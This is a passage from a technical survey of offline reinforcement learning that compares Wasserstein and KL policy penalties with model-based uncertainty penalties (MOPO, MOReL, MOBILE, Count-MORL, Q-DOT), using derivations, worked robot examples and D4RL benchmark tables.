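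Taking the distance between actions into account can also mislead. Suppose a robot faces an obstacle, and the recorded drivers steered one unit left half the time and one unit right the other half. A policy that always steers right is at a W₁ distance of 1, since half the mass has to move two units. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle is also at a distance of 1, since all the mass moves one unit. The KL divergence of the learned policy from the recorded one separates them more sensibly, at 0.69 for the first and infinity for the second. But it still penalizes always steering right, and Murphy points out that a KL constraint can limit a policy when the best choice is to put all the probability on one action.

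Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded example avoids this problem, because steering right then incurs no penalty. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023) do this for state-action pairs in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with a factor β that sets how much a difference in state counts. A very large β makes the policy imitate the actions recorded in each state, while a moderate β lets it use an action recorded in a similar state. Their explanation for why this limits overestimation also relies on Q̂ and Q being Lipschitz. Neither function changes much between the policy's action and a nearby action of the behaviour policy, and Q̂ is close to Q at the behaviour policy's action.

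Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, turns the nearest-neighbour idea into an explicit lower bound. If d is the distance to the nearest recorded pair, Q* the optimal Q-function and ε the largest error at recorded pairs, then

Q̂(s, a) − λd ≤ Q*(s, a) whenever λ ≥ L̂ + L* + ε/d

where L̂ and L* are the Lipschitz constants of Q̂ and Q*. The condition becomes impossible to meet as d approaches 0, where the penalty vanishes but an error of ε may remain. Subtracting ε separately repairs this.

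The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm that Wanjari tested, which reduces the rewards of isolated recorded transitions and never directly penalises untried actions. It raised the average normalised score over five runs on Hopper's medium-replay data from 80.1 without the penalty to 98.9, while HalfCheetah's score changed little, from 43.7 to 42.5.

### In the value target or only in the policy update

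A penalty can act at two points in an actor-critic method. Wu and colleagues define both for a general distance D between the learned policy's actions and the behaviour policy's. In either version, the actor maximises

E[Q̂(s, a) − αD(π(· | s), π_b(· | s))], with s from the dataset and a from π

With a **value penalty**, the critic's target contains the penalty as well. The critic minimises

E[(r + γ(Q̄(s′, a′) − αD(π(· | s′), π_b(· | s′))) − Q̂(s, a))²]

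where s, a, r and s′ come from the dataset, a′ comes from π, and Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. With **policy regularisation**, the critic uses the same formula with α = 0, and only the actor pays for distance.

The two versions can rank even recorded actions differently. Suppose two recorded actions give no immediate reward. The first leads to a state with an estimated value of 10, where the learned policy copies the data. The second leads to a state with an estimated value of 12, where the learned policy is 1.0 away from the data. With D = W₁, α = 5 and γ = 0.9, policy regularisation gives targets of 9 and 10.8, so the second action ranks higher. A value penalty gives 9 and 0.9 × (12 − 5) = 6.3, so the first ranks higher.

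A value penalty includes deviations that the policy will make later. If a policy is always 0.1 away, the penalties of 0.5 per step add up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, which equals the distance term in Fan and Ramadge's bound. Policy regularisation penalises only the deviation in the current state, by 0.5. It still limits the critic's values indirectly, because a′ comes from a policy that stays closer to the data. Omura and colleagues combine policy regularisation with implicit Q-learning, which trains the critic on recorded actions alone, so the learned policy's actions never enter the targets.

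### States outside the data

The bound holds in states where the dataset contains actions to compare with. In a state that no trajectory visited, there is no recorded action to measure distance from and no data to limit the critic's error. A network fitted to the behaviour policy still outputs a distribution there, but only by extrapolating. Like the robot that steers one degree off course, a learned policy can drift into such states through many deviations that each incur a small penalty.

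With a further assumption, closeness in actions does limit this drift. Suppose the next-state distribution changes by at most L_P per unit of change in the action. A lemma in *Beyond Penalization* (2026) then bounds the total variation distance between the states that two deterministic policies visit:

TV(d₁, d₂) ≤ C × L_P × max ‖π₁(s) − π₂(s)‖

Here d₁ and d₂ are the policies' occupancy measures over states, and C is a positive constant, unspecified in the lemma. Ran and colleagues bound the loss of return under a similar assumption.

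The maximum is over all states, including those outside the data, but training controls only an average over recorded states. The assumption on the dynamics is also restrictive. If the change in the next-state distribution is measured by total variation, a deterministic environment violates the assumption whenever different actions lead to different states, because even a tiny change in torque moves all the probability to a new point.

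## How is the error of a learned dynamics model charged against the reward?

A policy penalty applies to every departure from the recorded actions, even where a dynamics model could predict the outcome well. Another approach lets the policy choose actions freely inside the model, but subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step based on how wrong the model may be. *MOPO* (model-based offline policy optimization; Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) derives how large that penalty must be for the penalised return to stay below the true return.

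### From one wrong prediction to the whole return

Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) its return in the model, where P̂ replaces P and the rewards stay the same. Let V be the policy's value function in the real environment. The cost of a single wrong prediction is then

G(s, a) = E[V(s′)] with s′ from P̂, minus E[V(s′)] with s′ from P

If the model predicts open road worth 10 and the robot really lands in a ditch worth 2, G is 8.

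To get from single steps to the return, imagine runs in which the model supplies the first j transitions and the real environment supplies the rest. Call their expected return Wⱼ. With no imagined transitions this is the true return, W₀ = J(π), and as j grows it approaches Ĵ(π). Runs with j and with j + 1 imagined transitions differ only in the transition out of state sⱼ, so

Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ = γʲ⁺¹ E[G(sⱼ, aⱼ)], with sⱼ and aⱼ from a rollout in the model

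When we add these differences over all j, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × E[G(s, a)], with (s, a) from d̂

where d̂ is the policy's occupancy measure in the model. This is the telescoping lemma, and it is an exact equality. If every imagined transition overstates the value of what follows by 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the model overstates the return by 9 × 0.5 = 4.5.

The average is over pairs that the policy visits in the model, and a program can generate as many of these as needed. But G depends on the true dynamics P and the true value function V, and an offline learner knows neither.

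### Replacing the unknown value function

Yu and colleagues get rid of V by assuming only that it belongs to some class of functions. If V is c times a function in a class F, then G can't exceed c times the integral probability metric for that class:

|G(s, a)| ≤ c × d_F(P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a))

They give two main versions.

- **Bounded rewards.** If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), and |G| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) × TV(P̂, P).
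- **Lipschitz values.** If V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance between states, |G| ≤ L_V × W₁(P̂, P).

The total variation version uses test functions that range from −1 to 1. This makes the distance twice as large as in the version that ranges from 0 to 1, but the paper's appendix treats the two as equal. With the 0-to-1 distance, the bound has to be doubled if rewards can be both positive and negative, but it holds as written if rewards are never negative.

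When the environment and the model are both deterministic, W₁ is simply the distance between the predicted and the real next state.

### The penalised reward

Suppose we have a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than the distance d_F between prediction and truth. Yu and colleagues call this an admissible error estimator. They set λ = γc and replace the reward by

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

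Let J̃(π) be the return in the model with these rewards. To see that it is a lower bound on the true return, rearrange the telescoping lemma and then replace G by something at least as large, twice:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[r − γG] ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × E[r − γ|G|] ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × E[r − λu] = J̃(π)

All the averages are over d̂. Because the penalty sits inside the reward, any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise J̃ without modification.

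For example, a robot can follow one of two paths along a corridor. Neither path gives an immediate reward, and the next state's value rises by 2 for every metre the robot has advanced, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The model is exact except on the first step of path B, where it may be wrong by 0.3 metres.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted advance | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
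| Model error u | 0 | 0.3 m |
| Return in the model, 0.9 × 2 × advance | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Charge, 0.9 × 2 × error | 0 | 0.54 |
| Penalised return | 1.80 | 1.62 |

With the penalty of 0.54, the learner no longer chooses path B. If path B takes the robot only 0.9 metres, its true return is 1.62, which equals the penalised estimate, so any smaller penalty would have left the estimate too high. If path B takes the robot 1.5 metres, its true return is 2.70, and the learner has passed over the better path.

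The total variation penalty, which does not depend on the size of an error in a deterministic prediction, is far larger here. If rewards lie between 0 and 2, values lie between 0 and 20, and the penalty is 0.9 × 20 = 18.

### What the theorem guarantees

The lower bound alone doesn't show that the chosen policy is any good, since a bound can be low for every policy. Yu and colleagues' main theorem covers this. Write ε(π) for the discounted total of u along the rollouts of π in the model. The policy π̂ that maximises the penalised return then satisfies, for every policy π,

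J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π)

The proof is one line:

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λε(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π)

As with a policy penalty, the factor of 2 arises because the model may already have underestimated π's return by λε(π) before the learner subtracts the same amount. For path B the limit is 2 × 1.8 × 0.3 = 1.08. In the worst real case, the true return is 2.70 against 1.80, a loss of 0.90.

The inequality holds for every π, so we can compare π̂ with any policy. It implies that π̂ does almost as well as the behaviour policy, or better, if the model is accurate where the behaviour policy goes. The model is probably accurate there because it was fitted there, but the theorem doesn't prove it. How far π̂ can fall short of the optimal policy depends on the model's error along the optimal policy's rollouts, so the guarantee is weak if the dataset never comes near good behaviour. With exact dynamics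 and u = 0, the method would recover the optimal policy, but practical versions can fail even then because they cut rollouts short.

The theorem does not depend on how close the policy's actions are to the recorded ones. An unrecorded action receives no penalty if the model predicts its outcome correctly and u reflects that. Yu and colleagues wanted this freedom for datasets whose recorded behaviour is poor or was aimed at a different task.

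### What the code charges instead

Of the two bounds, Yu and colleagues preferred total variation. They acknowledge that the Wasserstein bound takes account of distances between states, but they call its Lipschitz assumption "generally impossible to verify in our setting", while bounded rewards are a mild assumption. Their program computes neither distance. It trains an ensemble of neural networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward, with mean μᵢ and standard deviations Σᵢ, and it uses

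u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖

which is the largest predicted spread of any network in the ensemble. Yu and colleagues state that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. They also leave λ for the user to set, so the value γc from the theory plays no part.

The closed form for Gaussians shows what the estimator omits. In a deterministic environment the true next state is a single point, and in one dimension

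W₂² = (predicted mean − real next state)² + σ²

The program penalizes σ but not the error in the mean. σ is still informative on recorded data, because training widens the predicted distribution wherever outcomes scatter around the mean. Away from the data, σ is an extrapolation, like the network's other outputs. If two networks predict positions a metre apart, each with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the penalty is based on the standard deviation and not on the distance between the predictions.

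The full algorithm builds on MBPO, a method for online learning that has no penalty:

1. Train seven networks on the dataset and keep the five with the lowest prediction error on 1,000 held-out transitions.
2. Start a rollout from a recorded state and run the policy for a few steps (one or five on the D4RL tasks), drawing one of the networks at random for each step.
3. Subtract λu from each imagined reward and store the transition.
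4. Update the policy by soft actor-critic on batches of 256 transitions, 5 per cent of them real and the rest imagined, and return to step 2.

### How MOPO performed in 2020

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 12 D4RL datasets with six random seeds each. The table gives normalised scores on four datasets and the average over all 12. "Value penalty" is the version of Wu and colleagues' method that puts a policy penalty in the critic's target.

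| Dataset | MOPO | MBPO, no penalty | Value penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 67.5 | 49.8 | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 63.3 | 9.7 | 45.3 | 35.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 17.8 | 12.7 | 81.3 | 6.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 23.7 | 56.0 | 0.8 | 111.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 36.7 | 23.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |

MOPO had the highest average score at the time and beat the version without the penalty on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was Hopper's medium-expert data, where MOPO averaged 23.7 and the version without the penalty averaged 56.0, though with a standard deviation of 34.5 between seeds. Imitation exceeded the expert's score on that dataset. MOPO was also weak on the medium datasets, and Yu and colleagues suspect this is because a single half-trained policy tries too few different actions for a model to generalise well.

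Two further tasks require the policy to act outside the recorded data. In the first, the recordings come from a HalfCheetah learning to run, and the researchers recalculated the rewards to favor jumping. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,808.6 under the new rewards. MOPO scored 4,016.6, and the best of the methods that hold the policy near the recorded actions scored 1,069.9. In the second, the recordings show a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the policy must make it run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,530.9 against a best recorded return of 2,311.9, but the value penalty also exceeded it, with 2,333, so this task separates the approaches less clearly. At 60 degrees MOPO fell well short of the best recorded trajectory (840.5 against 1,953.7), and at 90 degrees its average return was negative. In both tasks the researchers generated the rollouts with random actions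 instead of the learned policy because that worked better, whereas the theorem concerns errors along the policy's own rollouts.

They also replaced the heuristic with the model's true prediction error, ‖predicted next state − real next state‖, which a simulator can supply. In a deterministic simulator, this error equals the Wasserstein distance used in the theory.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay (raw return) | HalfCheetah jump (raw return) |
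|---|---|---|
| True prediction error | 6,984 | 3,819 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 | 4,017 |
| Disagreement between the networks | 6,449 | 3,577 |
| None | 6,409 | −981 |

On the medium-replay data, the heuristic penalty made no difference to the average, while using the true error as the penalty improved it by about 9 per cent. On the jumping task, the unpenalised runs varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 5,625, and separate runs of MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971. The penalty may therefore not be essential for this task. The safest conclusion is that it made results much more reliable.

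### A hard stop instead of a charge

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different safeguard at the same time. It treats a state-action pair as known if the algorithm can guarantee that the total variation distance between P̂ and P is at most α, and as unknown otherwise. Known pairs keep their full reward. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

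If κ equals the largest possible reward R_max and the distribution of starting states is known exactly, the return J_H(π) in this modified model satisfies

J_H(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γαR_max/(1 − γ)²

J_H(π) ≥ J(π) − 2γαR_max/(1 − γ)² − 2R_max/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ]

where T is the step at which the policy first meets an unknown pair in the real environment. For γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and α = 0.01, the term with α is 1.8, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10. The modified model can therefore overstate the true return a little, because errors below α go uncharged. The last term is 11.8 for a policy that meets an unknown pair at step 5, and 2.4 at step 20. Kidambi and colleagues also construct decision processes in which every offline algorithm loses nearly this much, so in the worst case no method could improve on the guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

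In practice they, too, rely on an ensemble without a guarantee. A pair counts as unknown if two of the four networks predict next states further apart than a threshold:

maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μⱼ(s, a)‖ > threshold

A threshold of 0.2 metres could make path B unknown. With κ = 1, its return would then fall to 0.9 × (−10) = −9, compared with 1.62 under the soft penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty is better here because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. However, a falsely predicted reward can outweigh a finite penalty if it is large enough, whereas a hard stop prevents the policy from collecting any later reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both methods assume a known reward function, and its analysis extends MOReL to a learned one.

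On the 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 over three seeds, well above MOPO. It did better on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets, scoring 108.7 on Hopper's medium-expert data, while MOPO did better on all four HalfCheetah datasets. These results don't settle whether stopping a rollout works better than penalising its reward, because the two methods also differ in how they detect uncertainty and optimise the policy.

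Kidambi and colleagues also ran a more informative comparison, testing their learner with and without the hard stop. On data from half-trained policies, the learner without it at first matched earlier methods that constrain the policy, but on three of the four robots its real return could collapse after a few hundred updates. With the hard stop, learning was steady, and the return in the modified model never rose far above the real return.

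### Charging only for errors that affect the value

A distance between next states treats all errors of the same size alike. A 0.3-metre disagreement between two networks about where a robot will stop is harmless on an open floor but serious beside a ditch. The Wasserstein bound accounts for the worst case by applying the steepest slope of the value function everywhere. In *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore describe penalties such as MOPO's as loose bounds on the error in the Bellman target, which is the quantity that matters.

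Their method, MOBILE, computes the target under different predictions and charges for the disagreement. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the penalty as

penalty(s, a) = Var[r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′))], over N samples of s′ from the learned dynamics

Taking the square root puts the spread in the same units as the reward. On the open floor, Q̂ is almost the same at both predicted positions, so the penalty is close to zero. If the edge of the ditch lies between the two positions and Q̂ drops by 50 across it, the two targets differ by 45, and their standard deviation is 22.5.

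The guarantee, which Akgül and colleagues take from earlier work, resembles MOPO's. If the penalty is at least as large as the error in the Bellman target at every state-action pair, the learned policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties that the optimal policy would incur. This requires bounding the error for only the current Q̂, not for a whole class of functions. However, Q̂ is unreliable away from the data. If it fails to give the ditch a lower value, the penalty disappears where it is needed. Sun and colleagues found that their penalty came much closer to the true Bellman error than earlier ones, and that MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most D4RL and NeoRL tasks.

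Akgül and colleagues object to the sampling. MOBILE uses ten samples, and a variance estimated from ten samples is noisy, which they argue slows training and calls for larger penalties. Their alternative, MOMBO, passes a mean and a variance through the critic network layer by layer. For a unit that outputs max(0, X), where X is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean output is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

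where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A similar formula gives the variance. For μ = 0 and σ = 1 the output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. MOMBO then treats this output as Gaussian and moves on to the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as two passes through the network and involves no random draws.

In their experiments, MOMBO trained faster than the sampling methods and ended at a similar level. Their theoretical case is less persuasive because it compares upper bounds on the loss. The bound for sampling contains a factor of R_max²/(1 − γ)² under a square root, which they put at 1.37 million for HalfCheetah. A bound this loose is weak evidence of how much a sampling method loses. MOMBO also has an approximation error, since it ignores correlations between units.

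The Wasserstein penalty is the model error multiplied by the slope of the value function, so a method can reduce the slope instead of the error. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, show that the smoother a value function is, the less its Bellman update changes when learned dynamics replace the true ones. They propose training a single model with a critic regularised to be smooth. This limits the error in the learned critic's Bellman target, but it doesn't smooth the true value function, on which MOPO's bound depends.

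### Charging for missing data

Ensembles share a weakness: networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, base the charge on the number of times n(s, a) that a pair occurs in the dataset. Suppose that the true dynamics are among |M| candidate models and that the learner picks the candidate under which the outcomes recorded for that pair are most probable. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

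TV(P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a)) ≤ min(1, √(2 log(|M|/δ) / n(s, a)))

With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, a pair recorded fewer than 20 times receives the maximum charge of 1. The charge falls to 0.31 after 200 recordings and 0.10 after 2,000.

In a continuous state space almost every pair occurs once or never, so the method, Count-MORL, converts pairs into short hash codes and counts how often each code occurs. This approximate count n̂ replaces n in the formula. Kim and Oh report that Count-MORL significantly outperformed existing methods on D4RL.

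Their guarantee applies only loosely to the program, because it assumes a separate fit for each pair, whereas a neural network fits all pairs together and may predict an unrecorded pair well. The error from approximate counting enters as a maximum over all pairs, so one badly hashed pair can spoil the bound. The bound on the overestimate of the return is also too large, at γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the average charge plus the counting error. For γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, an average charge of 0.1 allows an overestimate of 990, though no policy can have a return above 100.

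The estimators can give completely different penalties for the same action. In the next table, two networks predict where the robot will stop after an action never recorded in a similar state. Each network predicts a standard deviation of 0.02 metres. The table shows the penalties before multiplication by λ. The MOBILE row uses the standard deviation of the two targets and ignores the small predicted noise.

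| | Networks differ by 0.3 m on open floor | Networks differ by 0.3 m across the ditch edge | Both networks wrongly predict open floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Disagreement (MOReL's test) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Spread of Bellman targets (MOBILE) | 0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Count-based bound (Count-MORL) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the count-based penalty is high when both networks make the same mistake, and it would be just as high if both were right. Kim and Oh cite earlier evidence that the choice of estimator can change performance considerably.

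*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines these safeguards. It replaces the Gaussian networks with an energy function, which assigns low values to plausible transitions and high values to implausible ones. Training contrasts recorded transitions with false ones close to the data, so that the energy rises sharply just outside the valid outcomes. The algorithm ends a rollout when even the lowest energy among several sampled next states exceeds a threshold, and it reduces the Bellman targets according to the spread of Q-values across the samples. Both safeguards depend on the same energy function, so if it assigns low energy to a false outcome, the rollout continues, and the samples may cluster around that outcome and keep the penalty small.

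## How is a Wasserstein penalty on the policy computed?

A policy penalty is hard to compute when states are continuous, because almost every recorded state occurs only once and a single recorded action must represent the whole distribution π_b(· | s). Fitting a Gaussian to the recorded actions would allow the closed form for W₂, but it would misrepresent drivers who pass an obstacle on either side and never go straight.

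Researchers get around this in four main ways: they train an auxiliary network on the dual form, measure the squared distance to the recorded action, move the recorded actions with the gradient of a convex function, or hold the policy close to a generative model of the data. Some of these methods can underestimate the distance, which makes the penalty too weak.

### An auxiliary network for the dual form

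Wu and colleagues call their framework BRAC (behaviour-regularised actor-critic), and it accepts any divergence as the penalty. For the Wasserstein version, they train a network g(s, a) to act as the 1-Lipschitz function in the dual form of W₁. The penalty is the gap

E[g(s, a_π)] − E[g(s, a)], with (s, a) from the dataset and a_π from π(· | s)

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw 256 recorded transitions and sample an action from the learned policy in each recorded state.
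2. Take three gradient steps on g to widen the gap, minus a charge of 5 × E[max(0, ‖∇g‖ − 1)²] for slopes above 1.
3. Update the critic, then update the policy to increase Q̂ − α × gap.

This needs no model of the behaviour policy, because the recorded actions enter only through an average of g. However, the policy and g train against each other, so g can lag behind changes in the policy. Suppose every recorded driver steers at 0 and the learned policy steers at 1. The best test function is g = a, which gives the true distance of 1 and pushes the policy back towards 0. If the policy overshoots to −1, the gap under the old g becomes −1, and the penalty keeps falling as the policy moves further away, until g adjusts. A 1-Lipschitz g that is not optimal underestimates the distance. The penalty on steep slopes in g does not strictly enforce the Lipschitz limit, so g can also exceed that limit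 and overestimate the distance.

Wu and colleagues compared this penalty with three others on their four simulated robots, using five datasets for each robot. The others were MMD, KL computed from a policy fitted to the recorded actions, and KL computed from its dual form, which also needs an auxiliary network. The table shows returns averaged over the five datasets for the versions that also put the penalty in the critic's target.

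| Penalty | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
| KL, fitted policy | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| KL, dual form | 2,411 | 6,193 | 1,908 | 3,147 |
| Wasserstein, dual form | 2,487 | 5,987 | 1,957 | 2,795 |
| Half-trained policy, for comparison | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |

Every version improved clearly on the half-trained policy, and Wu and colleagues concluded that no divergence was consistently better or worse than the others. But the Wasserstein penalty never came first, and it came last on two robots. How they computed it may matter more than the distance itself. The two KL rows estimate the same quantity by different methods but differ by about 480 on Hopper, more than the Wasserstein penalty's shortfall on any robot. Wu and colleagues also found that dual forms seemed more sensitive to tuning. Each figure in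 the table comes from the best of 30 settings for that robot (six learning rates times five penalty weights).

### Squared distance to the recorded action

A much simpler method has no auxiliary network. TD3 is an online actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy, and its value targets use the lower of two critics' estimates. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one term to its policy update. The resulting method, TD3+BC (the letters stand for behaviour cloning, or imitation), minimises

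E[−λQ̂(s, π(s)) + ‖π(s) − a‖²], with (s, a) from the dataset

Here λ multiplies the value, so a larger λ weakens the penalty relative to the value. The method also divides the Q-values by their average size in the batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes. Fujimoto and Gu matched the best offline methods of the time with less than half the computation.

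Omura and colleagues point out that the added term is a 2-Wasserstein penalty. To see why, suppose the learned policy always takes action m in state s. All its probability sits at m, so there is only one possible coupling, which pairs m with every action of the behaviour policy in proportion to its probability. With nothing left to minimise,

W₂²(π, π_b) = E‖m − a‖² = ‖m − ā‖² + Var(a)

where a comes from π_b(· | s), ā is its mean and Var(a) is its total variance. A single recorded action per state gives an unbiased estimate of this average.

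The variance on the right-hand side doesn't depend on m, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the average recorded action, even when that action is bad. If half the drivers steer one unit left around the obstacle and half steer one unit right, always steering right has a squared penalty of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, while driving straight into the obstacle has a penalty of only 1. W₁ is the same for both policies.

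*Rethinking Optimal Transport in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Asadulaev, Korst and colleagues, 2024) shows the same averaging in a small experiment. An agent had to find the shortest path through 50 intermediate points, and the data consisted of three inefficient trajectories. A policy trained on the value plus a squared-distance term averaged the three trajectories instead of combining their best parts.

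Park and colleagues instead classify TD3+BC as a method with a KL penalty. This description fits if the policy is Gaussian with mean π(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ. The negative log-probability of a recorded action is then ‖π(s) − a‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and minimising its average is the same as minimising the KL divergence of π_b from π. If the policy is deterministic, the KL divergence is infinite whenever the recorded actions vary, so only the Wasserstein description is literally correct. Because the same loss implements both penalties, the success of TD3+BC is not evidence that a Wasserstein penalty is better than a KL penalty.

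When both policies are deterministic, the distance is simple enough to solve a constrained problem by hand. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for a safer action near the learned policy's action μ, within a Wasserstein limit that they define as half the squared distance. With a limit of σ and a linear approximation of the value, the best choice is

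μ + √(2σ) × G/‖G‖

where G is the gradient of a pessimistic value estimate at μ. For that estimate, they subtract half the gap between two critics from their mean, which gives the lower of the two. The method uses the adjusted action in the value targets, and σ shrinks from 1 to 0 during training. The limit is centred on the learned policy, though, so by itself it doesn't keep the policy near the data.

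Other design choices can matter more than the choice of distance. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReBRAC, which adds newer design choices to TD3+BC, including a larger network and a separately weighted penalty in the critic's target. In published results on the nine D4RL datasets for running robots, ReBRAC has a total normalised score of 796.9, compared with 677.4 for TD3+BC.

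### A transport map from a convex function

Omura and colleagues use Brenier's theorem to avoid adversarial training. Their method, Q-DOT, learns a function ψ(s, a) that is convex in the action and moves each recorded action a to

T(s, a) = ∇ₐψ(s, a)

The training objective is to maximise

E[Q̂(s, T(s, a)) − α‖a − T(s, a)‖²], with (s, a) from the dataset

If ψ = a²/2, then T(a) = a, so the method imitates the data and the penalty is zero. Adding 0.1a to ψ shifts every action by 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.01α. Adding 0.1|a| instead raises positive actions by 0.1 and lowers negative actions by 0.1, so drivers on both sides of an obstacle move further away from it.

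Because ψ stays convex throughout training, the average squared displacement equals W₂² between the behaviour policy and the moved actions, apart from sampling error. Representing ψ as an input-convex neural network guarantees this convexity. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, adds a linear term in the action, and applies a function that is convex and never decreases, such as max(0, x). Each of these operations preserves convexity.

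The map needs a recorded action as its input, and the robot has none when it acts in a new state. Q-DOT therefore trains a second policy, π_ρ, to imitate the moved actions by maximising

E[exp(β(Q̂(s, T(s, a)) − V̂(s))) × log π_ρ(T(s, a) | s)]

With β = 3, an action worth 1 more than the state's estimated value V̂(s) gets about 20 times the weight of an action worth exactly V̂(s). The policy that acts imitates the moved actions using these weights, so the exact distance applies to the moved actions, and the objective doesn't include the policy's own distance from the data.

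The values come from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains V̂ on recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error. Errors have weight τ where Q̂ exceeds V̂ and 1 − τ otherwise, so a high τ moves V̂ towards the value of the best recorded action. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10, τ = 0.9 gives V̂ = 9 instead of the average of 5.

Omura and colleagues also built an adversarial baseline, which combines BRAC's auxiliary network with the same IQL values. The table shows total normalised scores on three groups of D4RL datasets. In antmaze, a four-legged robot navigates a maze, and in kitchen, a robot arm performs household tasks.

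| Method | Running robots (9 datasets) | Antmaze (6) | Kitchen (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-DOT | 712.4 | 382.0 | 178.3 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 | 159.8 |
| Adversarial Wasserstein | 480.1 | 243.3 | 50.4 |
| Imitation | 466.7 | 100.2 | 154.5 |

(The adversarial method's nine scores for running robots add up to 484.4, not the printed 480.1.)

Q-DOT has a large lead over the adversarial version but not over IQL. Its 20-point lead over IQL on the running robots averages 2.2 points per dataset. If the errors on different datasets are independent, Q-DOT's total has a standard error of about 14, before allowing for uncertainty in IQL's score. On antmaze the lead is 4 points and the standard error is about 9. Most of the gain on the kitchen tasks comes from one dataset, where the score rose from 46.3 to 71.3, while on another it fell from 51.0 to 42.9.

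The learned map seems to move the right actions. In Hopper and Walker2d, Omura and colleagues found that it moved actions from low-return trajectories furthest and left those from high-return trajectories nearly unchanged. The pattern was less clear in HalfCheetah.

### Why the dual form worked in one study and failed in another

In every test Wu and colleagues ran, the dual form improved on the half-trained policy that had collected the data, while Omura and colleagues found it unstable. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. All of Wu and colleagues' datasets came from half-trained policies. D4RL's medium datasets are the most similar to these, and on them the adversarial method did about as well as IQL, scoring 48.6 on HalfCheetah, 61.2 on Hopper and 80.7 on Walker2d, compared with IQL's 47.4, 66.3 and 78.3. On the medium-expert data, it scored only 22.6 on HalfCheetah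 and 17.6 on Hopper, where plain imitation scored 55.2 and 52.5. Omura and colleagues explain that datasets with successful trajectories need strong regularisation, which the adversarial method failed to provide even with very large penalty weights.

The value learning also differed. BRAC uses the learned policy's actions to compute the critic's targets. Omura and colleagues found that this failed to learn adequately on D4RL, so their baseline uses values learned by IQL instead. The choice of value learning therefore helps explain why BRAC's original method failed on D4RL, but not why Q-DOT beat the baseline, since both used IQL.

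The third difference is tuning. Wu and colleagues searched over learning rates and penalty weights for each robot, and trained the auxiliary network at a learning rate of 0.0001. Omura and colleagues trained every network at 0.0003 and chose one weight for all nine running-robot datasets. Dual forms are sensitive to such settings, so more tuning might have improved Omura and colleagues' results. But they cite similarly weak D4RL results for BRAC with an f-divergence and an auxiliary network, which suggests that the problem is adversarial training rather than the Wasserstein distance.

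### Distillation from a flow model

Park and colleagues' method, Flow Q-Learning, first learns to imitate the data with a flow model, which gradually turns random noise into actions. Training draws Gaussian noise z, a recorded action a and a time t between 0 and 1. It then fits a velocity field v by minimising

E‖v(s, t, (1 − t)z + ta) − (a − z)‖²

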